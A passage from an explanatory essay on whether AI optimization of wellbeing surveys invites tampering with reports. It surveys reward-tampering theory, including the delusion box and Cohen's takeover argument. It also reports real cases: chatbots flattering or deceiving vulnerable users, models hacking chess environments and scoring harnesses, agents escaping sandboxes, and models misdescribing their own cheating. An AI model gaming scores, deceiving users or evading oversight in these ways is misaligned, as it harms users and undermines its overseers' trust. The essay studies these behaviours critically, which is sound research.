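If a university runs a second survey with its own sample and staff, the optimizer has to tamper with both or risk a visible disagreement. The extra cost may be trivial, since another 143 false answers cost another $7. The second survey protects more by letting people compare the results. With 1,000 people in each survey every year, the difference between the two yearly changes has a margin of error of about 0.25 points, so a comparison would usually reveal a half-point fraud in one survey but miss a fraud of a tenth of a point.

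An independent survey can fail for the same reason as the official one. If the government persuades everyone in the country that their lives are good, or coaches everyone on how to answer, both surveys will record the change and agree with each other.

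## How does reward-tampering theory describe changing observations instead of the world?

A program scored on life satisfaction receives only the numbers people report, not direct information about their lives. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that studies such programs, called agents. An agent takes an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. Theorists have worked out when an agent gains by tampering with its reward, but most of their models include little about how much effort tampering takes.

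### Where the reward comes from

In the textbook version, the world is in some state S at each time step, the agent's action affects the next state, and the reward depends directly on the state. The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards. In practice, somebody has to build the thing that computes the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. In a slightly simplified form of their notation,

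O_t = O(S_t; θ_O) and R_t = R(O_t; θ_R)

For a wellbeing score, S_t is the state of people's lives at time t, O_t is their recorded answers, and R_t is the published average. The setting θ_O covers everything that affects how lives turn into recorded answers, such as the wording of the question and the honesty of the respondents, and θ_R is the averaging rule.

Suppose five residents answer 2, 5, 7, 8 and 8, for an average of 6. If the agent helps the first resident until she honestly answers 7, the average rises to 7. If it leaves her as she is and records her 2 as a 7, the average also rises to 7. If it changes the rule so that answers below 3 don't count, the other four average 7 as well, so the agent receives the same reward in all three cases.

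Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. They find these goals by drawing causal diagrams and looking for paths from the agent's actions to its reward. In the example, one path runs through the residents' lives, another through the recording of answers and a third through the averaging rule. The agent has nothing to gain by a route if the path is missing, but a path shows only that it might gain something. The diagram doesn't show how much the agent would gain or how much effort that would take. Both are needed to argue that corrupting the reports takes less effort than improving lives, so they have to come from elsewhere.

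### Tampering with the rule, the feedback or the input

The agent can tamper with the reward function, with the human feedback that trains or corrects it, or with the information it receives. Everitt and colleagues treat feedback tampering as a form of reward-function tampering, because both change the rule the agent ends up with.

| What the agent tampers with | An example from Everitt and colleagues | An example with a wellbeing score |
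|---|---|---|
| The reward function | A game-playing agent uses a bug in *Super Mario* to run its own code and set the score | Excluding answers below 3 from the average |
| The feedback that trains it | An agent writes its own software update in place of the manufacturer's | Persuading the officials who review the index to adopt a more generous formula |
| The input | A self-driving car uses a GPS fault to appear to be at its destination | Coaching respondents, moving a question or editing the data file |

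Almost all the tampering in the reporting chain is therefore input tampering. The political questions before Gallup's ladder question, the answer booklets in Jiangsu and software-generated survey responses all changed what went into the average without changing the formula. In some cases, the type of tampering depends on how the system uses the answers. Coaching people on their satisfaction ratings is feedback tampering if a developer trains a reward function on those ratings, but input tampering if the ratings go straight into a fixed average.

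Everitt and colleagues count a change in how the world maps onto an agent's input as input tampering only if it takes the relationship outside the range the designers intended. A robot's camera shows something different whenever the robot turns its head, and nobody would call that tampering. Similarly, a statistical office might accept a switch from home visits to telephone calls, but not a bribe. The mathematics takes the intended range as given, so somebody has to set it. For a wellbeing score, that involves the old difficulty of deciding whether lowering a person's expectations improves their life.

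Reward tampering also excludes cases where the agent exploits a badly chosen target. If an index covers only adults and the agent neglects children, the agent has not interfered with anything. The index measures what its designers built it to measure, but they should have included children.

### Pictures taped to a camera lens

In the paper's main example, an agent pushes diamonds and rocks around a small grid by walking into them. Its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. In the version with input tampering, the agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of it, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds visible in the goal area. Each time the agent steps on a particular tile, a fake diamond appears in one of the four places it can see, but a fifth fake clears them all. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to little pictures that the agent tapes to its camera lens,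 since they stay in view wherever it goes.

The agent gets the highest reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. This earns 4 points per step, while a plan without fakes earns 1 because the grid has only one real diamond.

The paper doesn't say how long the episode lasts, and it charges the agent nothing for moving. To see what difference time makes, suppose that pushing the real diamond into the goal takes 2 moves. Suppose also that the agent needs 2 moves to reach the tile that makes fakes, 2 more for each fake after the first, and 4 to walk to the goal. With n fakes and an episode of T steps, it earns

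n × (T − 4 − 2n)

compared with T − 2 for the real diamond.

| Plan | Moves before any reward | Reward per step | Total in 12 steps | Total in 20 steps | Total in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the real diamond | 2 | 1 | 10 | 18 | 98 |
| Two fakes | 8 | 2 | 8 | 24 | 184 |
| Four fakes | 12 | 4 | 0 | 32 | 352 |

In a short episode, the real diamond is the best choice because the agent would spend too much of its time making fakes. In a long one, the fakes earn much more reward. A penalty for each move would favor getting the real diamond, which takes far fewer moves. With 20 steps, a penalty of just over 1.5 points per move is enough to make it the best choice. With 100 steps, the penalty would have to exceed 25 points, because the agent incurs it only while making the fakes but collects the reward for the rest of the episode.

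In this example the honest plan takes less effort, but a patient agent still tampers because fakes can produce a higher score than real diamonds can. This reason differs from the argument that tampering takes less effort, which compares two ways of getting the same rise in the score. It also applies to wellbeing. No country in the 2020 World Happiness Report averaged as much as 8, but false answers can raise an average to 10. A government that only needs to publish 6.5 may not pursue a higher score, but an agent told to get the highest score it can will, even where improving lives is easy.

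### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) described a more general version of the problem ten years earlier. It divided the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, where real events happen, and a "delusion box" that every observation passes through before reaching the agent. The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but with each action the agent can also send it a short program that rewrites them.

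A reinforcement learner can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau worked out how sure it must be that the box exists before it does so. Let p be the probability that there is a box, and r the average reward that the agent expects from acting honestly if there is one. Using the box is worth at least p × 1. Acting honestly is worth at most p × r + (1 − p) × 1, since without a box the agent might conceivably earn full reward. The first is larger when

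p > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent whose honest efforts would keep average life satisfaction at 6 out of 10 has r = 0.6, so it uses the box by the time p passes 71%. If it could honestly reach 9.5, it might wait until p was 95%. When lives are hard to improve, r stays low, so the agent tampers at a lower p. An agent that is certain the box exists will use it whenever its honest reward would be below the maximum.

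Effort matters more directly for another agent in the paper, which has a single goal and values reaching it half as much with each step of delay. If fake observations could satisfy the goal in s steps and real success would take l steps, this agent uses the box by the time p exceeds 2^(s − l). Suppose its goal is a published average of 7, each step is a year, faking takes one year and improving lives takes ten. The threshold is then 2^(−9), or about 0.2%, so even a small suspicion that the numbers can be tampered with would be enough for the agent to use the box. If improving lives took only two years, the threshold would be 50%. Within the early theory, this comes closest to the argument that corrupting reports can take less effort than improving lives, although it measures effort in time rather than money.

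Ring and Orseau found that an agent rewarded for correct predictions also uses the box to feed itself easily predicted observations. A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't use the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has made up, and Ring and Orseau suggest building advanced AI this way. That would help a ministry little, since an agent whose only goal is to learn about people's lives has no reason to improve them.

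The agents in the paper are idealized, and no computer could run them. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. Their agents can use the delusion box without using any resources, but they do consider one risk, that the environment might alter the agent's code. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box then behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it already has full reward and can lose it only if something changes its program.

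### Why an advanced agent might test its own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, ask how an agent would come to aim at the reward signal. When people reward an agent because something in the world pleases them, the agent has to work out what pleased them. It may conclude that sending the reward was itself what pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

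Michael Cohen explained the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1, and a camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far. The distal hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it is the number that reaches the camera. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which rules out the distal hypothesis, and from then on the agent plans to control what the camera sees.

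With a life satisfaction survey, an agent can form more hypotheses about what determines its reward than it can with the magic box. There is roughly one for each link in the reporting chain, which runs from people's lives to their judgements, their spoken answers and the file that records them. As long as nobody interferes, all the links rise and fall together, so the agent can't tell which hypothesis is right. If it changed one record and saw the average move, it would learn that lives, judgements and spoken answers affect its reward only through the file.

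Cohen lists six assumptions behind the argument. Two of them concern cost.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and runs a test when the information is worth more than the test costs. **(Cost)**
3. It has no strong built-in bias that makes the distal hypothesis far more plausible than the proximal one.
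4. Experiments are cheap compared with what the agent could gain from them. **(Cost)**
5. Its possible actions are varied enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

A simple case shows how assumptions 2 and 4 work together. Suppose an agent earns 0.7 per step honestly and thinks there is a 10% chance that it could earn 1 per step by tampering. Finding out takes 5 steps, during which it earns nothing. If the agent has N steps in total, the test pays when

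0.1 × 0.3 × (N − 5) > 0.7 × 5

or when N is more than about 122. An agent that cares only about its next 50 rewards would not bother. One that plans over thousands of steps would run the test even if it took ten times as long.

Cohen thinks the third assumption is false for a chess program, because "I am rewarded for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one involving a computer on planet Earth that evaluates chess games. Cohen has also designed an agent to violate the second. One of the podcast's hosts suggested showing the agent some false rewards in training and marking them as false, for instance by pressing a button. The agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal hypothesis, that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Cohen left open whether enough such measures could make the proximal hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider.

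None of the six assumptions is that tampering takes few resources, and in Cohen's account it takes about as many as anything could. People would switch off an agent that they caught covering the camera, so the agent would have to take over the world first. It would then spend every available resource on protecting its reward, to raise the chance of full reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, because nothing in its objective penalizes using energy or effort. Cohen's argument therefore relies on premise 4 of the cost argument, that nothing penalizes the optimizer for tampering, but not on premise 3, that tampering takes fewer resources. The threat of being switched off is a penalty, but a capable enough agent would disable the switch. Fines and audits, which seem to restrain officials, have the same weakness against an agent that could overpower the auditor.

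Assumptions 5 and 6 are the most demanding, and ordinary survey fraud doesn't require them. Cohen doubts that a less capable agent would do much damage, since people shut down anything that looks bad. But tampering with a survey may not look bad, and an agent that controlled only the survey could go unnoticed for a long time if it raised the answers slowly enough.

Cohen also discusses a case similar to a wellbeing score, where the reward is a person's statement of how satisfied they are. An agent that believed the distal hypothesis would have a reason not to seize power, because the person might be unhappy about it. If the agent believed the proximal hypothesis instead, it would only need to control the keyboard to get a high reward.

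### Judging plans by the current reward function

One remedy changes which reward function the agent uses when it compares plans. An ordinary agent at time k looks for actions that maximize the sum of

R(S_t; θ_t)

over future steps t, where θ_t is whatever rule will be in force at the time. It can raise this sum by arranging for a more generous rule. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that the agent should instead maximize the sum of

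R(S_t; θ_k)

where θ_k is the rule in force now. A more generous rule next year then adds nothing to the value of a plan. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, argue that a clear principle like this means designers don't have to guess which agents are safe.

Everitt and colleagues test the idea on another version of the grid, where the reward function starts out wrong and rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent walks past a human user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent sets both to +1 and collects everything.

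An agent that judges plans by its current reward function leaves the tiles alone, but whether it avoids the user depends on how it predicts its own future behavior. If it foresees that a correction would make it stop collecting rocks, it avoids the user and keeps collecting them. If it plans as though it will always follow its current reward function, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds as intended. A designer must therefore choose between an agent that protects its reward function from accidents and one that lets people correct it.

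For a wellbeing score, this remedy would stop the agent from changing the formula. In the example with five residents, the present rule counts the answer of 2, so a plan to ignore that answer would still score 6. But recording the 2 as a 7 would score 7 under that rule, so the agent would still gain by doing it. Nearly all tampering with surveys affects the answers rather than the formula, so the remedy prevents the less likely kind of tampering.

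It also depends on the reward function being private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A national index isn't private, because ministries and towns change their behavior when the formula changes, especially if their budgets depend on it. An agent could therefore have reasons to influence the formula that are unrelated to its own reward.

A related approach scores the agent's actual results by the rule people would have given it if it had followed some harmless policy and left them alone. For life satisfaction, this would mean judging people's current lives by the standards they would have had without the agent, so the agent would gain nothing by lowering their expectations. But it would have to estimate those standards, and nobody can ask people how they would have judged their lives in a history that did not happen. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent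 eager to learn people's preferences might use bad methods, such as interrogating them.

### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

Bill Hibbard proposed another remedy in 2012, which is that the reward should depend on what the agent believes about the world rather than on what it observes. The agent that tapes a picture of a diamond to its lens now observes a diamond, but it knows that it taped the picture there. Its model of the grid therefore doesn't show a diamond, and the reward stays the same. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares this with his own reasons for not taking methamphetamine. He predicts from his model of the world that as an addict he would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he judges that future by his current values.

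The remedy works in the grid under certain conditions. The agent can see where the diamonds are before it tampers and can clear its view afterward, so training a model to predict its observations favors one that tracks the real diamonds. The reward function must also read the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent could gain by adopting beliefs that the function misreads. The agent also mustn't gain by corrupting its own model. Everitt and colleagues show that it has no such incentive if it plans as though the present model will stay in use, the reward function is fixed, and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. They have not shown that anyone can build such an agent at a useful scale.

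Life satisfaction fails the first condition because nobody ever observes it directly, only what a person says or does. A model trained to predict survey answers needs to represent only what helps predict them, which may not include true satisfaction.

A man might answer 4 on a wellbeing survey before an agent acts and 8 afterward. If the agent edited his record, its model will probably include the edit, and a belief-based reward would give it no credit. If it paid him, its model might include a rule that people who have been paid say 8 whatever they feel. But if it spent six weeks teaching him to dwell on the good things in his life, one model could say that he is now more satisfied, and another that he has learned how a grateful person answers. Both models predict an 8 and might predict the same answers for years, so the agent can't use the survey to work out which is right, and its reward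 depends on which one it happens to hold.

| What the agent does | If it judges plans by the current formula | If its reward depends on its beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the averaging rule | No gain | May still gain, unless its designers combine both remedies |
| Edits the file | Still gains | No gain, if its model includes the edit |
| Coaches respondents | Still gains | No gain, if its model can tell coached answers from honest ones |
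| Lowers expectations | Still gains | Depends on what its model counts as satisfaction |

Hibbard acknowledges that the agent needs an accurate model of its environment, but argues that an agent without one has simpler problems. He compares it to a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. This reply works when the mistake soon becomes obvious, but an agent with a wrong model of satisfaction could go for decades without making a wrong prediction. Designers could specify the link between satisfaction and answers, but they would then rely on their own theory of wellbeing, and the agent would look for whatever that theory overrates.

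Cohen and colleagues also discuss five other ways to avoid the problem, and have concerns about each: short planning horizons, imitating people, choosing among reasonably good actions instead of always taking the best, risk aversion, and inferring goals from people's behavior. Short horizons show the difficulty for wellbeing most clearly. An agent that cares only about the next few rewards has little reason to experiment or seize power, but it has just as little reason to produce lasting gains. The figure of $70,000 per WELLBY for Swedish lottery prizes assumes 20 years of benefit. An agent that looked one year ahead would count only a twentieth of that benefit, raising the price to $1.4 million per WELLBY and making it even more attractive to coach this year's respondents instead.

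### Does training by reward produce an agent that wants reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that training an agent with reward need not produce a reward optimizer. Most of these arguments depend on the assumption that it does. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, an agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimizer if it chose getting the reward without the pizza over eating the pizza without the reward.

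The objection turns on how training works. In the methods Turner has in mind, called policy-gradient methods, the system tries an action, and the training algorithm then adjusts the system to make that action more likely if it earned a high reward. In the simplest version, the adjustment is proportional to

reward × (the direction that makes the action more likely)

The training algorithm uses the reward, but the system it trains doesn't need a concept of it. A host of Hear This Idea compared this to breeding dogs. If a breeder keeps choosing the dog that is best at some trick, later generations will be good at the trick, though no dog learned about the selection. By the same reasoning, a system trained on satisfaction surveys might just acquire habits that tended to precede high scores, such as helping people find work.

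In a note added in September 2023, Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world. That excludes the planners described by Ring and Orseau and by Everitt and colleagues, which are designed to compare plans by predicted reward. The dispute is about which kind of system future AI will resemble.

Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done by habit. An agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another must look for something, such as a number in the corner of the screen, that shows what it should be trying to do. It then treats an observation as evidence about its goal, and it could tamper with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it "reward". Cohen also doubts that a system could collect far more reward than any person does unless it was trying to. The argument is persuasive for systems that must work out new goals as they go, but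 weaker for a system that spends years on a single familiar task. Cohen agrees that such a system may never consider the proximal hypothesis.

Even if Turner is right, tampering can become a habit once a system has stumbled on it and scored well. If an untrained system tampers by accident with probability q in each trial, the chance that it does so at least once in n trials is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With 10,000 trials, the chance of tampering at least once is 63% if q is 1 in 10,000 and 1% if q is 1 in a million. For such a system, the price in dollars matters less than how similar tampering is to what the system already does. A chatbot is unlikely to edit a statistical office's database by chance, because that takes a long series of unusual steps. But changing a few words in a question can make people answer more cheerfully, and a chatbot that conducts wellbeing interviews will do this by accident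 in its first week. Finding out how often trained systems go on to exploit such accidents requires experiments on language models rather than theory.

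## Have AI systems gamed the people or records that score them?

AI systems have gamed both. Chatbots trained on users' approval have learned to flatter and mislead them, and AI agents have altered the tests and files that score their work. These systems' scores came from thumbs-up ratings, automated graders and code tests, not national wellbeing surveys, so each result applies to wellbeing scores only as far as the situations are alike.

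### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are attractive training data because companies get them from their users for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot to maximize these ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, another language model decided how those users would rate the conversation, and training made the approved replies more likely. The conversations took place in four settings.

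| Setting | The simulated user | What won approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as use drugs | Support for the idea | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking software fails | Not hearing about the failure | To say the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip |
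| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Trying it and having a good experience | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model gave almost no harmful replies, apart from some in the advice setting and a tendency to agree with users about politics. The harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as it continued. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in other models, the largest more than three times the size of the first.

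The booking setting closely fits the argument that corrupting reports can take less effort than improving lives, because honest work could not produce a ticket, while a false confirmation took one sentence. The therapy setting fits less well, because discouraging drug use takes about as many words as encouraging it. The harmful reply saved the chatbot no effort but got a better rating, just as the agent in the grid got more reward from fake diamonds than from the real one.

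The timing of the ratings also favored bad advice, because users in the therapy setting rated a single reply before it could have helped or hurt them. A survey sent right after the conversation would miss the harm, but a yearly life satisfaction survey would probably detect some of it, since a person who had spent the year using drugs might well report lower satisfaction.

### Singling out 2% of users

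At first, Williams and colleagues assumed that every user would reward harmful replies. They then made the therapy setting more realistic, so that only 2% of users did so and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to recognize the vulnerable users from their background information, encouraged them to do harmful things, and behaved properly with everybody else. In the main version, the background information hinted that these users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, but the result held without those hints.

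Training produced this strategy even though the gain from it must have been very small. Suppose that 90% of ordinary users approve of sound advice and 30% approve of harmful encouragement, while 30% of vulnerable users approve of sound advice and 90% approve of harmful encouragement.

| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 30% = 88.8% |
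| Encourages everyone | 0.98 × 30% + 0.02 × 90% = 31.2% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | 90% |

A developer watching the average would see it rise by 1.2 percentage points and might take this for a slight improvement in the product.

An optimizer could raise a life satisfaction average in the same way. If it found the 2% of respondents who were easiest to influence and moved each of their answers up by 5 points, the average would rise by 0.1 points. The other 98% would notice nothing, so few people could report the scheme.

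Standard tests mostly missed the problem. The trained chatbots often did no worse than the original on public tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not change. Reading conversations should work better, since at that rate a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one vulnerable user (1 − 0.98^100). But the reader also has to recognize the harm, and language models used as judges sometimes missed subtle harm.

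Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. It did improve scores on the public tests, which made the chatbot look safer than it was. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer people away from making them.

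The researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied, and the reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user's wellbeing. They note that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Still, an optimizer's explanation that it is helping people is weak evidence that it is.

All of these users were simulated, so the experiments cannot show how many real people would reward a chatbot for harmful advice. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. They did not test real users, because doing so would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues of the same kind of problem with lower stakes, where training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

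The conversations were also short. Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender system can't make someone addicted in a single step, but a capable one might do it over many steps. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, though they attribute this result to unstable training. A system that optimized satisfaction over a year would have far more opportunities to change people, and these experiments provide little evidence of how it would use them.

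### The GPT-4o update

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, partly on real users' approval. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

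OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

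A simple example shows how adding a signal can tip the balance. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.5 points lower than an honest one on the main signal but 0.8 points higher on users' ratings. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, flattery wins when

0.8 × w > 0.5 × (1 − w)

or when w is above about 38%. At a weight of 35%, training would still favor honesty. At 40%, it would favor flattery, although each signal measures exactly what it did before.

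OpenAI ran its standard evaluations before releasing the update. The results looked good, but none of the evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

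The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the company had also used in training. A reply that won approval by flattering people would do well in both training and the test.

Unlike the simulations, this case involves real users and a real product. But the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and newer data, and OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed. The thumbs-up data is therefore a likely but unproven cause of the sycophancy. Approval ratings also can't show whether the flattery made anyone's life worse.

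OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would bring the target closer to life satisfaction. It should discourage flattery that people later regret, but not influence that leaves them pleased with the outcome, as with Alice and her unhealthy diet.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving AI agents from public posts. A language model labeled 328 of them as sycophancy, 87 as faked metrics and 45 as tampering with tests. People who enjoy being flattered have little reason to complain, so the true share of sycophancy could be much higher.

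### Agents that interfered with their own scores

In an early experiment on tampering with records, published in 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a carefully designed sequence of tasks, beginning with easy forms of gaming such as sycophancy, to see whether the models would go on to tamper with their own reward. According to Williams and colleagues, the models did so only in very rare cases.

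*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 studies of dangerous behavior in AI systems. Two of them concern reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. These two included evidence that models can move from simple gaming to tampering directly with their reward, and that standard remedies do not fully prevent it. But the behavior was uncommon, and nobody had confirmed that it arises under natural conditions. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence "weakly plausible", which describes its quality, not the probability of harm. The rating covers only systems available up to the middle of 2025.

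Models tamper much more often when they have no honest way to succeed. Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game environment in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted to hack in 36% of its 123 runs.

The chess models could not win honestly, so cheating was their only way to win. Improving people's lives is usually possible but expensive. The models' situation is closer to that of an optimizer with an impossible target, such as a minister with no budget. A fairer comparison would match the models against opponents they could beat with effort, then measure how often they cheated as the opponents got stronger.

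AI agents sometimes cheat even when cheating takes a lot of effort. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A person would find that exhausting, but an agent that isn't penalized for effort may keep going as long as it has some chance of a higher score. If so, making tampering harder work deters a human official much more than it deters an AI agent.

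### What models believe about the grader

A model can cheat without aiming for reward, because training may have reinforced a habit of cheating. To distinguish habit from reward-seeking, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. If a model ignores the grader, the two copies should behave alike.

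Researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in its training. They gave both a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
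| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was about five times as sensitive to its beliefs about the grader as the earlier one. This sensitivity also grew during training, on average, across 14 coding tests in which the researchers varied the model's beliefs about the grader's style preferences, such as whether it prefers double quotation marks. In a separate experiment, they compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a copy that had learned to cheat on tests. The original shifted toward the grader's preferences by an average of 33 percentage points, and the copy shifted by 86.

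These results weaken Turner's objection that training with reward need not produce a system that wants reward. Some training evidently makes models consider what the grader will reward, and more training can strengthen the effect. However, the o3 versions had received no safety training, so they are not the models OpenAI's customers use, and the effect grew on only some of the tasks. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model values high scores for their own sake or as a means to something else.

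The last column of the table is partly encouraging, because the late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A grader that could recognize honest work might therefore get it. But a wellbeing survey records an honest 8 and a coached 8 as the same score, so a model that follows the grader would have no reason to prefer the honest one.

### Agents that rewrite their own software

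A self-improving agent is the closest parallel to an official with access to the data file. It repeatedly edits its own harness, the software that runs the language model. The harness also tests each new version, records the results and decides which version to keep. The agent can therefore raise its score by getting better at its tasks or by changing how the harness measures and records its results.

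In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) had a language model audit the public records of five self-improving systems. The model flagged tampering in 18.3%, 29.6%, 63.1%, 73.6% and 84.6% of the systems' respective rounds of editing. In one illustration, an agent makes many useful changes along with a two-line edit that replaces its recorded accuracy with a perfect score. Tampering often carried over from one version to the next in the series that led to a system's best agent.

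These rates are uncertain because nobody has verified which real edits were tampering. Wang and colleagues tested their auditor on edits they had planted. When it had to find the tampering unaided, it caught about 75% of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If a round contained ten harmless edits, each with that 6.3% chance of being flagged, the auditor would raise at least one false alarm 48% of the time (1 − 0.937^10). The definition of tampering is also broad, covering exceeding permissions and leaving out required steps as well as inflating scores.

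But false alarms alone may not explain the large differences between the systems. All five could edit their own software, yet the auditor flagged one more than four times as often as another. If these figures are even roughly right, access to the record does not determine how often an agent tampers with it.

### How often models cheat when nobody asks them to

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) look more like ordinary use, because nobody prompted the models to cheat. The models had to find a hidden piece of text in a simulated computer system while following rules about what they could attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes broke these rules or went outside the task to reach the goal.

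The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, based on 475 runs each. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports the lowest rate of the five, 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With that many runs, chance could explain most of the gaps between models with similar rates, but probably not the gap between 14.1% and 7.8%. AISI treats the rates as minimums because its automated monitor may miss some attempts.

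When asked afterward, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said it was permitted, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a real misunderstanding. Their written reasoning frequently didn't mention the cheating either. However, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a study by Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes did include an explicit rationale. Reading a model's reasoning may therefore catch many cases on some tasks and few on others.

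Instructions and threats reduce cheating but don't end it. The security firm Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the models cheated in 33.0% of runs with the basic instructions, and in 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more when told not to.

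The threat may have had limited force because failing was the likely result anyway. With the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Suppose that cheating always works unless somebody catches it, and that a model solves a task honestly with probability h. If q is the chance of getting caught, cheating gives the better chance of passing when

1 − q > h

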